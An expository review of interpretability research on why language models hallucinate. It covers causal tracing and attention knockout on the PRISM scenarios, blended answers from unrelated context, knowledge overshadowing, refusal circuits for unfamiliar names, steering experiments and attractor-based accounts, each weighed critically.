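Saynova and colleagues then ran causal tracing and attention knockout separately on each PRISM scenario. For causal tracing, they calculated the fraction of the probability removed by noise that each hidden state restored, so that high-probability predictions would not dominate the average.

Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle MLP sublayers at the subject's last token, as Meng and colleagues' account predicts. The late layers at the prompt's last token mattered most for generic text and unstable guesses. No single position was decisive for cue-based guesses.

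Attention knockout also separated the scenarios. These are the approximate largest falls in the probability of GPT-2 XL's prediction:

| Scenario | Blocking the subject | Blocking the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Unstable guesses | 40% | 50% |
| Cue-based guesses | little or none | 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

The researchers conclude that late MLP sublayers at the last token produce both kinds of guess. For cue-based guesses, the evidence comes mainly from a third method, which translates each sublayer's output directly into a predicted word. With this method, the predicted answer appeared in the output of the MLP sublayers at the last token. Like a probe, the method only reads the computation, so it gives weaker evidence of a cause than an intervention would.

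Unstable guesses depend at least partly on the subject, since blocking it lowers their probability by 40 percent. Hagström, one of PRISM's two lead researchers, notes in the doctoral thesis *Representations, Retrieval, and Evaluation in Knowledge-Intensive Natural Language Processing* (2025) that guesswork also seems to draw on some knowledge in the weights, though differently from exact recall.

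Blocking the subject made GPT-2 XL's name-based guesses only slightly less likely, which is puzzling. If the model guesses "Japan" from the name Hirashima Hideyoshi, information about the name has to reach the end of the sentence, so the block should have had a large effect. Wording-based guesses became more likely, which makes sense because they don't need the subject. Saynova and colleagues don't explain the small effect on name-based guesses. One possibility is that the information first moves to the words in between, such as "who has a citizenship of", and from there to the end, a route the knockout doesn't block.

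Mixing the scenarios hides these differences. When the researchers combined 330 cases of recall, 340 cue-based guesses and 330 unstable guesses, they again found the peak at the subject's last token, although two thirds of the cases were not recall. The earlier studies could therefore have got their results by averaging over such a mixture, although this does not prove that they did.

Two things limit what this contrast shows. All the subjects in the recall set are real and well known, while all those in the cue-based set are invented. The experiment therefore shows how GPT-2 XL handles unfamiliar names, but not what happens when it has stored a fact and a cue suggests the same answer, as with Astrid Lindgren and Sweden. The last token also matters more for improbable predictions, so some of the difference between recall and guessing may be a difference in confidence.

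Saynova and colleagues also trained a small neural network to recognise the four scenarios from the causal-tracing results. It was right 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it mistook 28 of 250 cue-based guesses for exact recall, and 52 of 250 cases of exact recall for cue-based guesses. This is good evidence that the causal-tracing results differ between scenarios on average, but the network makes too many errors to be reliable for a single answer.

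Newer models may not share the pattern for recall. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied on early MLP sublayers at the subject's last token, but early attention sublayers contributed more in Alibaba's Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The researchers tested each model on 100 CounterFact sentences that it completed correctly, but they didn't remove those it could have guessed from a cue, so their results mix recall with guessing in the same way as the studies they set out to check.

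### Names and associations in newer models

Recent models make fewer claims about people who do not exist. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, claimed to know only 3 to 5 percent of the control names in a test of public figures. However, when a name closely resembled a public figure's, the model matched it to the real person 66 percent of the time. This suggests the same kind of confusion as "Nina Schopenhauer", although treating such a name as a misspelling is often reasonable. The test asked whether the model knew the person, and a model could say no and still guess a nationality if asked for one.

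Evidence about how strongly names sway models is mixed. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a case in which Mistral-7B, a small open model, was given text saying that Li Wei lived in Russia but followed the name's cultural association. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found a much weaker effect in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones changed accuracy by only about 1 percentage point when the surrounding text led to the answer. The second result is stronger evidence because it covers many questions rather than a single example, but an average can hide changes in individual answers that cancel each other out.

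Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the strength of the cue. They trained small models on profiles of 10,000 fictional people with attributes such as birth city and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the researchers drew it at random. They then asked the models about people who were not in the training data. The higher ρ was, the more often the models gave the answer that went with the surname.

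Nobody knows ρ for real training data, so for existing models the researchers used Wikipedia to estimate how closely the names and terms in a question are associated with those in the model's answer:

J = (articles mentioning both) / (articles mentioning either)

In tests that included GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, the models gave answers with a higher J more consistently over ten attempts and rated their confidence in them higher, even when the answers were wrong. One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The term "computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the Association and 0.0099 with the Academy.

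J is a rough measure because it is also high for real, well-documented connections, which a model may remember. The surname experiment is better evidence that a cue causes the guess, but it used models that are tiny by current standards. Together, these two pieces of evidence make it likely that models newer than GPT-2 and Llama 2 also guess from cues, and that the cue can be a profession or a topic as well as a name.

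### Is a cue-based guess a fault?

One objection to all this is that guessing from a cue is sound statistical inference. If someone knows only a person's name, the best estimate of their nationality follows from Bayes' rule:

P(country | name) ∝ P(name | country) × P(country)

A model that answers "Japan" for Hirashima Hideyoshi does roughly what this formula recommends. People also use models to guess nationality from names. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) describes prompts that ask for the most likely of 99 nationalities, one of which has the model first reason about features such as the ending "-ovich". People wouldn't call the answer a hallucination, because the prompt asks for a prediction.

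Wang and colleagues call the correlations behind such guesses spurious, but their mathematical analysis partly supports the objection. They consider data with a strong pattern in some regions. In one such region, the label is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, so its expected value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Outside these regions, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a learner can only memorise it.

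Certain learning methods fit every training example and still generalise well. Wherever the pattern is strong, their outputs provably end up close to 0.98 in size, including for examples outside the training set. These methods are simpler than language models but approximate very wide neural networks. A method that memorises each example separately avoids confident guesses about new cases but learns nothing general.

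The confidence is justified in this setting because a guess that follows the pattern is right 99 percent of the time. But the output doesn't show whether the learner has seen the example or is inferring the label from similar ones.

The objection's strength also depends on the cue. Names carry real information about nationality, and the name "Fiat Multipla" correctly identifies the car's manufacturer. But the answer "Canada" for Balo Windhair's citizenship reflects what tends to follow a phrase in the training text, which is a poor guide to citizenship, and nothing about the name Olre Hellspirit makes Hell a likely birthplace. Sound inference also uses all the available evidence. If a document states where Li Wei lives, a model that answers from the name has reasoned badly, however reliable the name would have been on its own.

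A model should mark even a good inference with "probably", especially when nobody asked for a guess. *AdvSumm* (2025) discusses BART, an older model that adds nationalities to its summaries of articles based on people's names, as in the Dr. Kim example. The errors also fall on a particular group, people whose names do not match their background, and the model will tend to be wrong about them every time.

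The objection is therefore right that not every cue-based guess is a malfunction, but leaving out "probably" is still a fault. Even this criticism is a little unfair to GPT-2 XL. A chat model can add the word, but GPT-2 XL was built to continue text, and a prompt such as "Joseph Clay was originally from" leaves no natural place for it.

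## How do models combine fragments into an answer that no source contains?

Blended answers draw on more specific information than guesses from a name do, and all of that information may be accurate. In the main example from *Stochastic Chameleons*, Llama-3 8B correctly completes "The original language of A Secret was" with "French". If the sentence "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" comes first, the model answers "Japanese". It still names a language, as the question requires, but the unrelated sentence changes which language it picks.

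### An unrelated sentence before the question

The researchers built 106 million prompts of this kind from ParaRel, a dataset of unfinished sentences about 39 relations, such as a film's original language or a person's employer. They put each of about 3,900 unrelated statements before each of about 27,600 questions and recorded the most likely next word. Training text is unlikely to contain such pairs, so a changed answer probably reflects the added statement rather than a memorised passage. All the models were base models, trained only to continue text.

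| Model | Correct, question alone | Correct, with added sentence | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.2% | 43.1% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 57.1% |

Accuracy does not capture most of the effect. For Llama-3, a correct answer became wrong in 11.5 percent of prompts, and a wrong answer became correct in 7.4 percent. These cases made up half of the changes, and in the other half one wrong answer replaced another.

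Llama-3 lost about a quarter of the answers it got right without the added sentence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier study of six models in which added text displaced the answer learned in training in over 60 percent of cases, whether or not the text was relevant. The effect's size evidently depends a lot on the models and the test.

A changed answer is not always a blend, because the added sentence may only reorder answers that were already likely. The researchers therefore sort the model's three most likely answers to each prompt into two groups, using "context" for the added sentence alone:

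- A context-based candidate is in the top three with the added sentence but not in the top ten for the question alone.
- A query-based candidate is in the top three with the added sentence and in the top ten without it.

A context-based candidate came first in about a quarter of Llama-3's prompts. The researchers examined 500 such candidates by hand, including some that did not come first. Of these, 81.6 percent reflected an identifiable feature of the added sentence, 84.4 percent were of the type the question called for, and 71.0 percent met both conditions.

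Someone looking for a link between a sentence and an answer can often find one. The researchers accepted "Danmark", for example, because the added sentence mentioned Svend Asmussen, a Danish violinist. A statistical test gives some protection against this. For each type of answer, they paired 100 statements with 100 questions each and measured how strongly a statement s and its candidate a go together:

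PMI(s, a) = log [P(s, a) / (P(s) × P(a))]

The average was about 4, where 0 would mean that the two are independent.

Adding a statement before a question can change the model's answer. When asked for the original language of *A Hunting Accident*, the model answers "English". It answers "Italian" after "Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera" and "Japanese" after "Toyota Alphard, produced by Toyota". Neither statement mentions a country or a language, so the model must also be using information about Ponchielli and Toyota stored in its weights. If the added statement contains a word of the type the question asks for, the model tends to copy it. For example, after reading that Dominique Sanda's mother tongue is French, it gives French as the original language of *Puss in Boots*.

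### Two routes to the last token

To see how the answer forms, the researchers translated the hidden state at the last token into words at each of Llama-3's 32 layers. On average, words for the type of answer, such as "languages", are stronger than specific answers in the lower layers and weaker in the higher ones. The type words are about as strong without the added sentence, so they depend on the question.

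In one prompt, a sentence about a Honda Civic precedes a question about the original language of *Tow Truck Pluck*, a Dutch film. "Languages" is the most likely word through much of the middle of the model. "English" replaces it between layers 20 and 24, and "Japanese" becomes the most likely only in the final layer. Usually the final answer is clearly ahead earlier, by about layer 29.

The researchers then used a version of causal tracing to find where the competing answers come from. They added the noise either to the names in the unrelated sentence or to the subject of the question. The model starts to combine information about the question's subject around layer 8, and information from the unrelated sentence reaches the last token starting at layer 17. Both routes are active whichever answer the model gives, and the stronger one determines that answer.

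Attention knockout tests whether these routes affect the answer. In 1,000 prompts where a context-based candidate had won, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the added sentence at layers 17 and 24. The candidate's average probability fell from 25.5 to 13.1 percent, while that of the query-based candidate rose from 8.6 to 14.8 percent. In 465 prompts, the answer changed to a query-based candidate, for example from "Japanese" to "French". In another 1,000 prompts, where a query-based candidate had won, they blocked attention to the question instead, and 225 answers changed to a context-based candidate. Mistral and Pythia gave similar results.

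This is good evidence that the added sentence contributes to the answer through a separate route. Blocking two other layers lowered the context-based candidate's probability by only about 4.5 points, compared with 12.4 at layers 17 and 24. These layers are less distinctive for the question, since blocking two lower layers lowered the query-based candidate's probability slightly more (9.5 points, against 8.4). Of the first 1,000 answers, 407 stayed context-based, so some information from the added sentence probably gets through at other layers. The paper calls the two routes "circuits", but identifies only the layers involved, not the individual attention components.

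### Leakage in chat models

Completing odd pairs of sentences with a base model is very different from answering a user with a chatbot. Research on "semantic leakage" covers more ordinary prompts. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found that irrelevant details in a prompt influence the output of 13 models. Given a prompt in which someone likes yellow, for instance, a model may make that person a school bus driver.

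Models do this even when the detail describes someone else, and in that case it can't be defended as a weak inference about the person, as guessing nationality from a name can. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", where Henry's taste in animals is no evidence about Michael's food. They compared each answer with one the model gave without the first sentence, and counted how often the answer given with koalas in the prompt was closer in meaning to "koalas". Chance is 50 percent. All nine models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above it, and four scored higher when the detail belonged to the other person than when it belonged to the same person.

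The measure counts a tiny shift in meaning the same as a large one, so it does not give the share of answers that are wrong. A second test in the same paper better shows how large the effect is. When someone in the prompt merely walked past a place or thing stereotypically linked to women, such as a cosmetics store, the models called that person female 34.8 percent of the time, versus 14.2 percent with a neutral prompt.

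Larger models also seem to have this problem. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, context-based candidates became the answer almost as often in Llama-3 70B as in the 8B model. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a scaling analysis by Smilga in which larger models leaked more.

### Fragments of a question

Models also blend information when the prompt contains only a question. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, explain this through fragments of the prompt, which they call subsequences. A fragment consists of some of the prompt's tokens in their original order, with or without gaps. Its association with an answer measures how much more likely the answer becomes when the fragment is present:

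Ψ(answer, fragment) = log [P(answer | fragment in prompt) / P(answer)]

If the fragments act independently, their associations add up:

log P(answer | prompt) = log P(answer) + Σ Ψ(answer, fragment)

The sum includes every fragment of the prompt. If two answers are about equally common overall, the model gives the one with the larger sum, and a single strong fragment can determine which one that is.

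Sun and colleagues illustrate this with OLMo-7B and a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El". The right completion is "Elvis Crespo". The fragment "singer … New York … El" favours it, but the shorter fragment "singer … El" is also strongly associated with other singers. The researchers then add the sentence "He never watched the Lion King". Elton John composed songs for that film, so the sentence is, if anything, evidence against him. But the fragment "Lion … King … El" is strongly associated with his name, and the model becomes more likely to produce it. The resulting claim, that Elton John was born in New York, combines a birthplace from the prompt with a person from memory.

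A model relies on fragments because most long sequences of words occur only once in its training text, too rarely for it to learn what follows each one. Sun and colleagues show that, in a simplified transformer, the training signal for a fragment is limited by the fragment's frequency multiplied by the gap between the model's prediction and the data. A rare fragment therefore gets little correction even when the prediction is far off.

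The researchers trace an error by creating hundreds of variants of the prompt, with some tokens swapped for similar ones, and searching for the fragment most strongly associated with the wrong answer. When GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from a link it could not open, it described a different paper, the well-known one on the Adam training method. The fragment most strongly associated with this error consisted of the website's name and a few digits of the paper's number. GPT-4o still answered "Adam" when almost everything else in the request was replaced with random text.

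For OLMo, the researchers could also check the training corpus. Among documents containing a fragment, they measured the share that also contained the wrong answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the fragment reproduced the error, which supports the idea that the associations come from the training text.

The equations are less convincing. Fragments of one sentence overlap, so they cannot be independent, and Sun and colleagues present this part as an intuition, not a proof. The account is also very broad. A whole question counts as one of its own fragments, so almost any answer, correct or not, can be attributed to some fragment. The account is most informative when researchers can trace an error to a short fragment that produces the same error in unrelated text, as with Adam.

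Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe a similar competition between associations inside the model. In their example, "Elon" and "tech" lead the model to Musk, although the question is about the less famous Elon Ganor. They score the strength of the correct associations relative to all active ones, and find that models with lower scores make more errors (a correlation of −0.863). Part of this correlation follows from how the score is defined, because the score is low whenever a wrong association dominates.

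### Knowledge overshadowing

A stored fact can also lose to a more common one that resembles it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists and got a list that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both men. The answer fits "AI scientists" but ignores "female". In their terms, condition A overshadows condition B if B makes almost no difference to the answer y:

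p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

Suppose the training text often pairs A and B with the answer C, and occasionally pairs A and D with the answer E. If A overshadows the rest of the question, the model answers C in both cases. It then falsely claims that A and D lead to C, even though every training example was true.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with made-up "facts" consisting of random tokens, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it gave that answer to the common question. For Pythia-2.8B, the figure was 63 percent when the common facts outnumbered the rare ones 10 to 1, and 93 percent at 100 to 1. The training data contained no errors, so data errors cannot explain these results.

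In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, fitted the relative error rate R to a simple formula:

R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones, and α and P₀ are constants. The same form, with other constants, also fits when P is replaced by model size or by the length of the whole question divided by the length of its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word "singer" is one token out of seven, and a model answers "Kim Jong Un".

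Prompt length changed GPT-4o's answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of survival. The researchers changed the setup so that the cat was dead from the start. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly answered that the chance of finding the cat alive was 0 percent. When the question described the box at length, the model answered 50 percent, as in the usual puzzle. The word "dead" appeared in both prompts but made up a smaller part of the longer one.

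The claim that overshadowing increases with model size seems to conflict with *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which models factual recall as improving with model size and topic frequency. Both can be true, because a larger model may store more facts overall and still favour the common answer more strongly when a rare fact resembles it. But Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of model size using small artificial datasets and models of up to 13 billion parameters. They could not vary size or training data for models such as GPT-4o. Their formula also cannot hold indefinitely, since an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

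An overshadowed fact may still be in the weights. Zhang and colleagues hide the neglected words to get a shortened question X′, and then score each possible answer by how much the full question X favours it over X′:

score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

The method lowers the probability of answers such as "Yoshua Bengio" that are just as likely when "African" is removed from a question about a famous African machine-learning researcher. On questions about when invented events took place, it raised the accuracy of the chat version of Llama-2-7B from 41.4 to 65.0 percent. Because the dates were arbitrary, the model had probably stored many of the facts it had failed to give.

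### When does a blend have a source?

Every part of the answer "Japanese" can be traced to one of three causes: the question calls for a language, the added sentence mentions Honda, and the weights link Honda to Japan. These are sources if any cause counts as a source, but none of them connects Japan with the film.

A model also joins separate facts when it names the capital of Lindgren's country of birth, but those facts concern the same country and together determine the answer. The facts about Honda don't establish anything about the film, so a blend like this one has no source, even if all its parts can be traced and the answer happens to be right.

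Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, apply a similar standard to AI agents that compare products or handle customer requests. They check each claim about the item that an agent has chosen against what the agent saw of that item, and distinguish three kinds of failure:

- The claim is true of another item that the agent looked at.
- The claim repeats a requirement from the user as if it were a property of the item. An agent might call a jacket waterproof only because the user asked for a waterproof one.
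- The claim contradicts the item's record, and neither of the other explanations applies.

They call all three "phantom merges" and reserve "pure hallucination" for claims that have no identifiable source and contradict nothing in the record. The first two kinds are blends. The third may not be, because the agent may have made up the value. This third kind accounts for 99.7 percent of Mixtral's phantom merges in airline tasks. In telecom tasks, 54.1 percent of the runs with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B contained a phantom merge, and all the faulty claims belonged to another item. A check that only looks for the value somewhere in what the agent read would pass all of these claims.

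Academic references raise the same problem, because each has several parts that readers can look up separately. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 false references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. He judged 66 wholly invented and 27 mainly mixtures of real and invented elements. One mixture cites a real paper but omits two of its authors, adds another researcher, and gives the wrong conference and year.

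Checking each part separately can miss such mixtures. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash write references using web search. They label a wrong field "substituted" if its content comes from a different paper or the wrong version (1.0 percent of fields) and "fabricated" if it has no verifiable source (1.8 percent). But they count a field as correct if it matches any version of the paper. A reference with the preprint's year and the journal's page numbers could therefore pass in every field, although no such publication exists.

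However, Ansari also classed as wholly invented a reference to a supposed 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d", which had appeared in the reference list of an earlier preprint. If the model learned it there, the reference is false but has a source, like the claim that Edison invented the light bulb.

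## Why does a model answer at all when it has no fact to recall?

A language model produces a next token whether or not its weights hold the relevant fact. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". The model seems to have no information about anyone of that name, but such sentences in training text usually end with a sport. When the researchers asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a person.

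Chat models learn to decline in this way after their initial training on text. A model that declines a question about Batkin but answers one about the basketball player Michael Jordan needs some internal signal that separates the two names.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with the help of sparse autoencoders. A hidden state carries information about many things at once, and a sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to separate them. It approximates a hidden state h as a weighted sum of fixed directions d, plus a constant b:

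h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The directions far outnumber the dimensions of h. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises every nonzero weight a, so only a few directions are active for any one token. Many directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone, and researchers call them features.

The researchers asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They then scored each feature on the hidden state at the last token of the name:

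s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown entities. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another is active for "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

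To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the chat model's hidden states, a technique known as steering:

h_new = h + αd

Steering with the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, whatever the type of entity. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, although it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

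The additions were about twice as large as the hidden state, so they show the feature's effect when it is greatly exaggerated. A second experiment gives better evidence about normal use. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer far less often.

The same features also affect recall. According to Geva and colleagues, attention at the end of the sentence extracts the required attribute from the subject's last token. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention components that do this in Gemma attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced these components' attention even to known names. A model may therefore use less information about the subject when it answers about an unfamiliar name. This would fit what Saynova and colleagues found in GPT-2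 XL, whose cue-based guesses barely changed when they blocked attention to the subject, although the two groups studied different models.

The autoencoders came from Gemma's base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Later training therefore seems to have taught the model to refuse based on a distinction it already made.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a name to the first word of its reply. They built attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers other features and the probability of the next token. For the question of which sport Michael Batkin plays, the graph has two competing paths:

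- Features related to sport raise the probability of naming one.
- "Can't answer" features raise the probability of an apology. Features that are active in any chat between a user and an assistant switch them on, so they are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

In Batkin's case, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the model apologizes. In Jordan's case, features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball".

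The researchers then activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical".

Other results fit less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, although steering with one such feature was enough to make Gemma decline. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

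The same circuit suggests how a refusal can fail. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. The model declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known" features, enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the model declined for Karpathy too.

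The circuit evidently responds to whether the name is familiar, not to whether the model knows the requested fact. Once nothing stops the model from answering, it has to give a title, and a famous paper from Karpathy's field is a likely one. The answer then credits a real author with a real paper that he didn't write.

The researchers assume that the model had no stored knowledge of any paper by Karpathy. If another wording of the prompt had produced a correct title, the answer would count as misrecalled, and the circuit would explain why the model answered but not why it failed to recall the fact.

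### Models that answer by default

Some chat models don't seem to decline by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts that the training text probably contained, and events after the training data ends. Kazei counts every wrong answer as a confabulation unless the model declines, which is broader than the usual definition.

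Qwen answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined to answer 147. All 147 were about events after its training data ends, and nearly all questions of that type mention a year. Qwen never declined a question about an obscure fact, and it got about two thirds of those wrong. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named another actor instead of Rod Steiger.

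Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and declines only when something in the question, apparently a recent date, triggers a refusal. Llama behaves more like Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Llama didn't correctly answer a question about recent events, it declined 97.5 percent of the time, compared with about a third for Qwen. Kazei attributes the difference to the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that teaches the model to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Grading that gives no credit for declining could make a model more likely to answer.

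Kazei ran a steering experiment to test how much Qwen's decision to decline depends on a single direction in its hidden state. Kazei trained a probe to separate Qwen's upcoming refusals from its upcoming wrong answers, then added the probe's direction to the hidden state once, just before the first word of the reply. Each row of the table covers 30 questions, and the size of each addition is given relative to a typical hidden state.

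| Original reply | Push towards refusal (0.9 times) | Push away from refusal (1.2 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 97% begin like a refusal, 30% become refusals | None begin like a refusal |
| Refusal | 100% remain refusals | 77% become wrong answers |
| Correct | 57% remain correct | 93% remain correct |

Qwen's refusals typically begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". After the push, most of the wrong answers began in this style but went on to state something false. Forcing the model to open this way, without changing its hidden states, also produced a refusal about one time in three. The direction therefore appears to control how a reply begins rather than which facts the model can recall.

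Gemma gave a similar result. Pushes no larger than its usual hidden state turned 30 to 40 percent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 percent for pushes in random directions. Llama gave too few wrong answers to questions about recent events for a clear test.

### Is there a feature for making things up?

Some researchers have looked for a direction associated with inventing an answer, as distinct from features for unfamiliar names in the question or for a coming refusal. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) built a dataset of varied prompts to study how models make up facts about unknown entities. They used sparse projections to extract directions associated with this behaviour, and report that steering with them changes the behaviour with little disruption to the model. Because the dataset is about unknown entities, such a direction could reflect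 the unfamiliar subject as much as the act of inventing an answer.

*HalluSAE* (2026) reports features for particular kinds of error. Two of them go with wrong numbers and two others with one entity replacing another.

Kazei found that one of 32,768 features in Qwen was active in every refusal. Adding that feature's direction made Qwen begin its responses like refusals on all 30 questions it had originally got wrong. Kazei found no general confabulation feature that played the same role for wrong answers. The closest candidates tracked the topic, phrasing or format of an attempted answer. Kazei therefore describes confabulation as the ordinary process of answering with the fact missing.

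The search covered one set of features at one layer. These features came from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in Qwen's hidden states. A general confabulation feature could exist elsewhere, but the findings can be explained without one. Unfamiliar subjects and particular types of error can each have their own features even if no feature represents invented answers as a group.

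The tendency to answer may also have more to do with compliance than with facts. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues (2025), who found that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons reliably predict hallucinations. These neurons also contribute to over-compliance, or going along with whatever a prompt asks for, and are already present in base models.

### Do invented answers settle anywhere?

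Another group of studies uses terms from dynamical systems theory to examine where the hidden state goes when a model makes something up. An attractor is a state that a system returns to after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. A hidden state changes from layer to layer and from token to token, so a stored fact might act as an attractor.

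Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, argue that a made-up answer has no attractor basin of its own. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to give a five-digit code for each of 1,600 artificial identifiers, E000000 to E001599, and then asked it about identifiers it had never seen. The model could not have stored codes for these or inferred them from the identifiers, but it still gave codes confidently.

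Their explanation is that the hidden state of a learned identifier falls into the basin for its code, while that of an unlearned one drifts. The final step, which converts the hidden state into probabilities, works the same way in both cases. In one version of the experiment, the average uncertainty about the next digit was only 0.17 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for ten equally likely digits, yet the correct digit ranked below 1,000 other tokens.

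Liang and colleagues also report that the share C of invented answers with nearly maximal confidence follows a simple formula:

C = exp(−c / Δ)

Here c is a constant, and Δ is the average gap between the scores of the leading tokens. The gap grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, so larger models would make fewer errors but be more confident in those that remain.

Drifting describes only about half of the cases. The researchers followed the hidden states for 60 unlearned identifiers, which have no correct basin. In 29 cases the state kept wandering, and in 31 it fell into the basin of a code that belonged to another identifier. The invented codes matched memorised ones 17 to 21 times as often as expected by chance, but only about 16 percent of the matches belonged to the identifier with the nearest hidden state. Most matches came from a general bias towards codes the model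 had been trained on.

Before this training, the model had correctly declined to give codes for unseen identifiers. Every new example included a code in the reply, and training on them made the model stop declining. This supports Kazei's view that training sets the default. It also suggests a limit to the finding about Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei's questions were mostly about real events and people, and a Qwen model may be more likely to decline when the subject is unfamiliar.

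Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, make nearly the opposite claim, that hallucinations collapse into stable regions of their own. They calculated the average hidden state for correct answers and for hallucinated ones, and tested whether distance from these averages separates the two groups. The results, as AUROC, depend heavily on the task:

| Dataset | Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
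|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that need several steps) | 0.91–1.00 | not tested |
| HaluEval, short answers | 0.73–0.99 | 0.57 and 0.70 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.51–0.68 | not tested |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.52–0.73 | not tested |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61–0.77 | 0.94 for both |

High scores show that the two groups differ on average, but not that a hidden state enters a region and stays there. The best scores are also the hardest to interpret. The prompt templates for MuSiQue and the short HaluEval answers include an answer from the dataset, so the model seems to have been reading wrong answers instead of producing them. Three of the models separated the MuSiQue answers perfectly by their third layer, which suggests that the wrong answers differed in some superficial way.

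Cherukuri and Varshney also derive a link between the shape of a region and the number of valid answers, |A|:

variance of correct states / variance of hallucinated states ≥ C log(|A| + 1)

This C is a different constant, which depends on the model. The bound rises with the number of valid answers, but the measured ratio was lower for summaries, which have countless valid versions (1.0 to 1.5), than for questions with one answer (1.8 to 10). The bound and these measurements can both be right only if C is much smaller for summaries.

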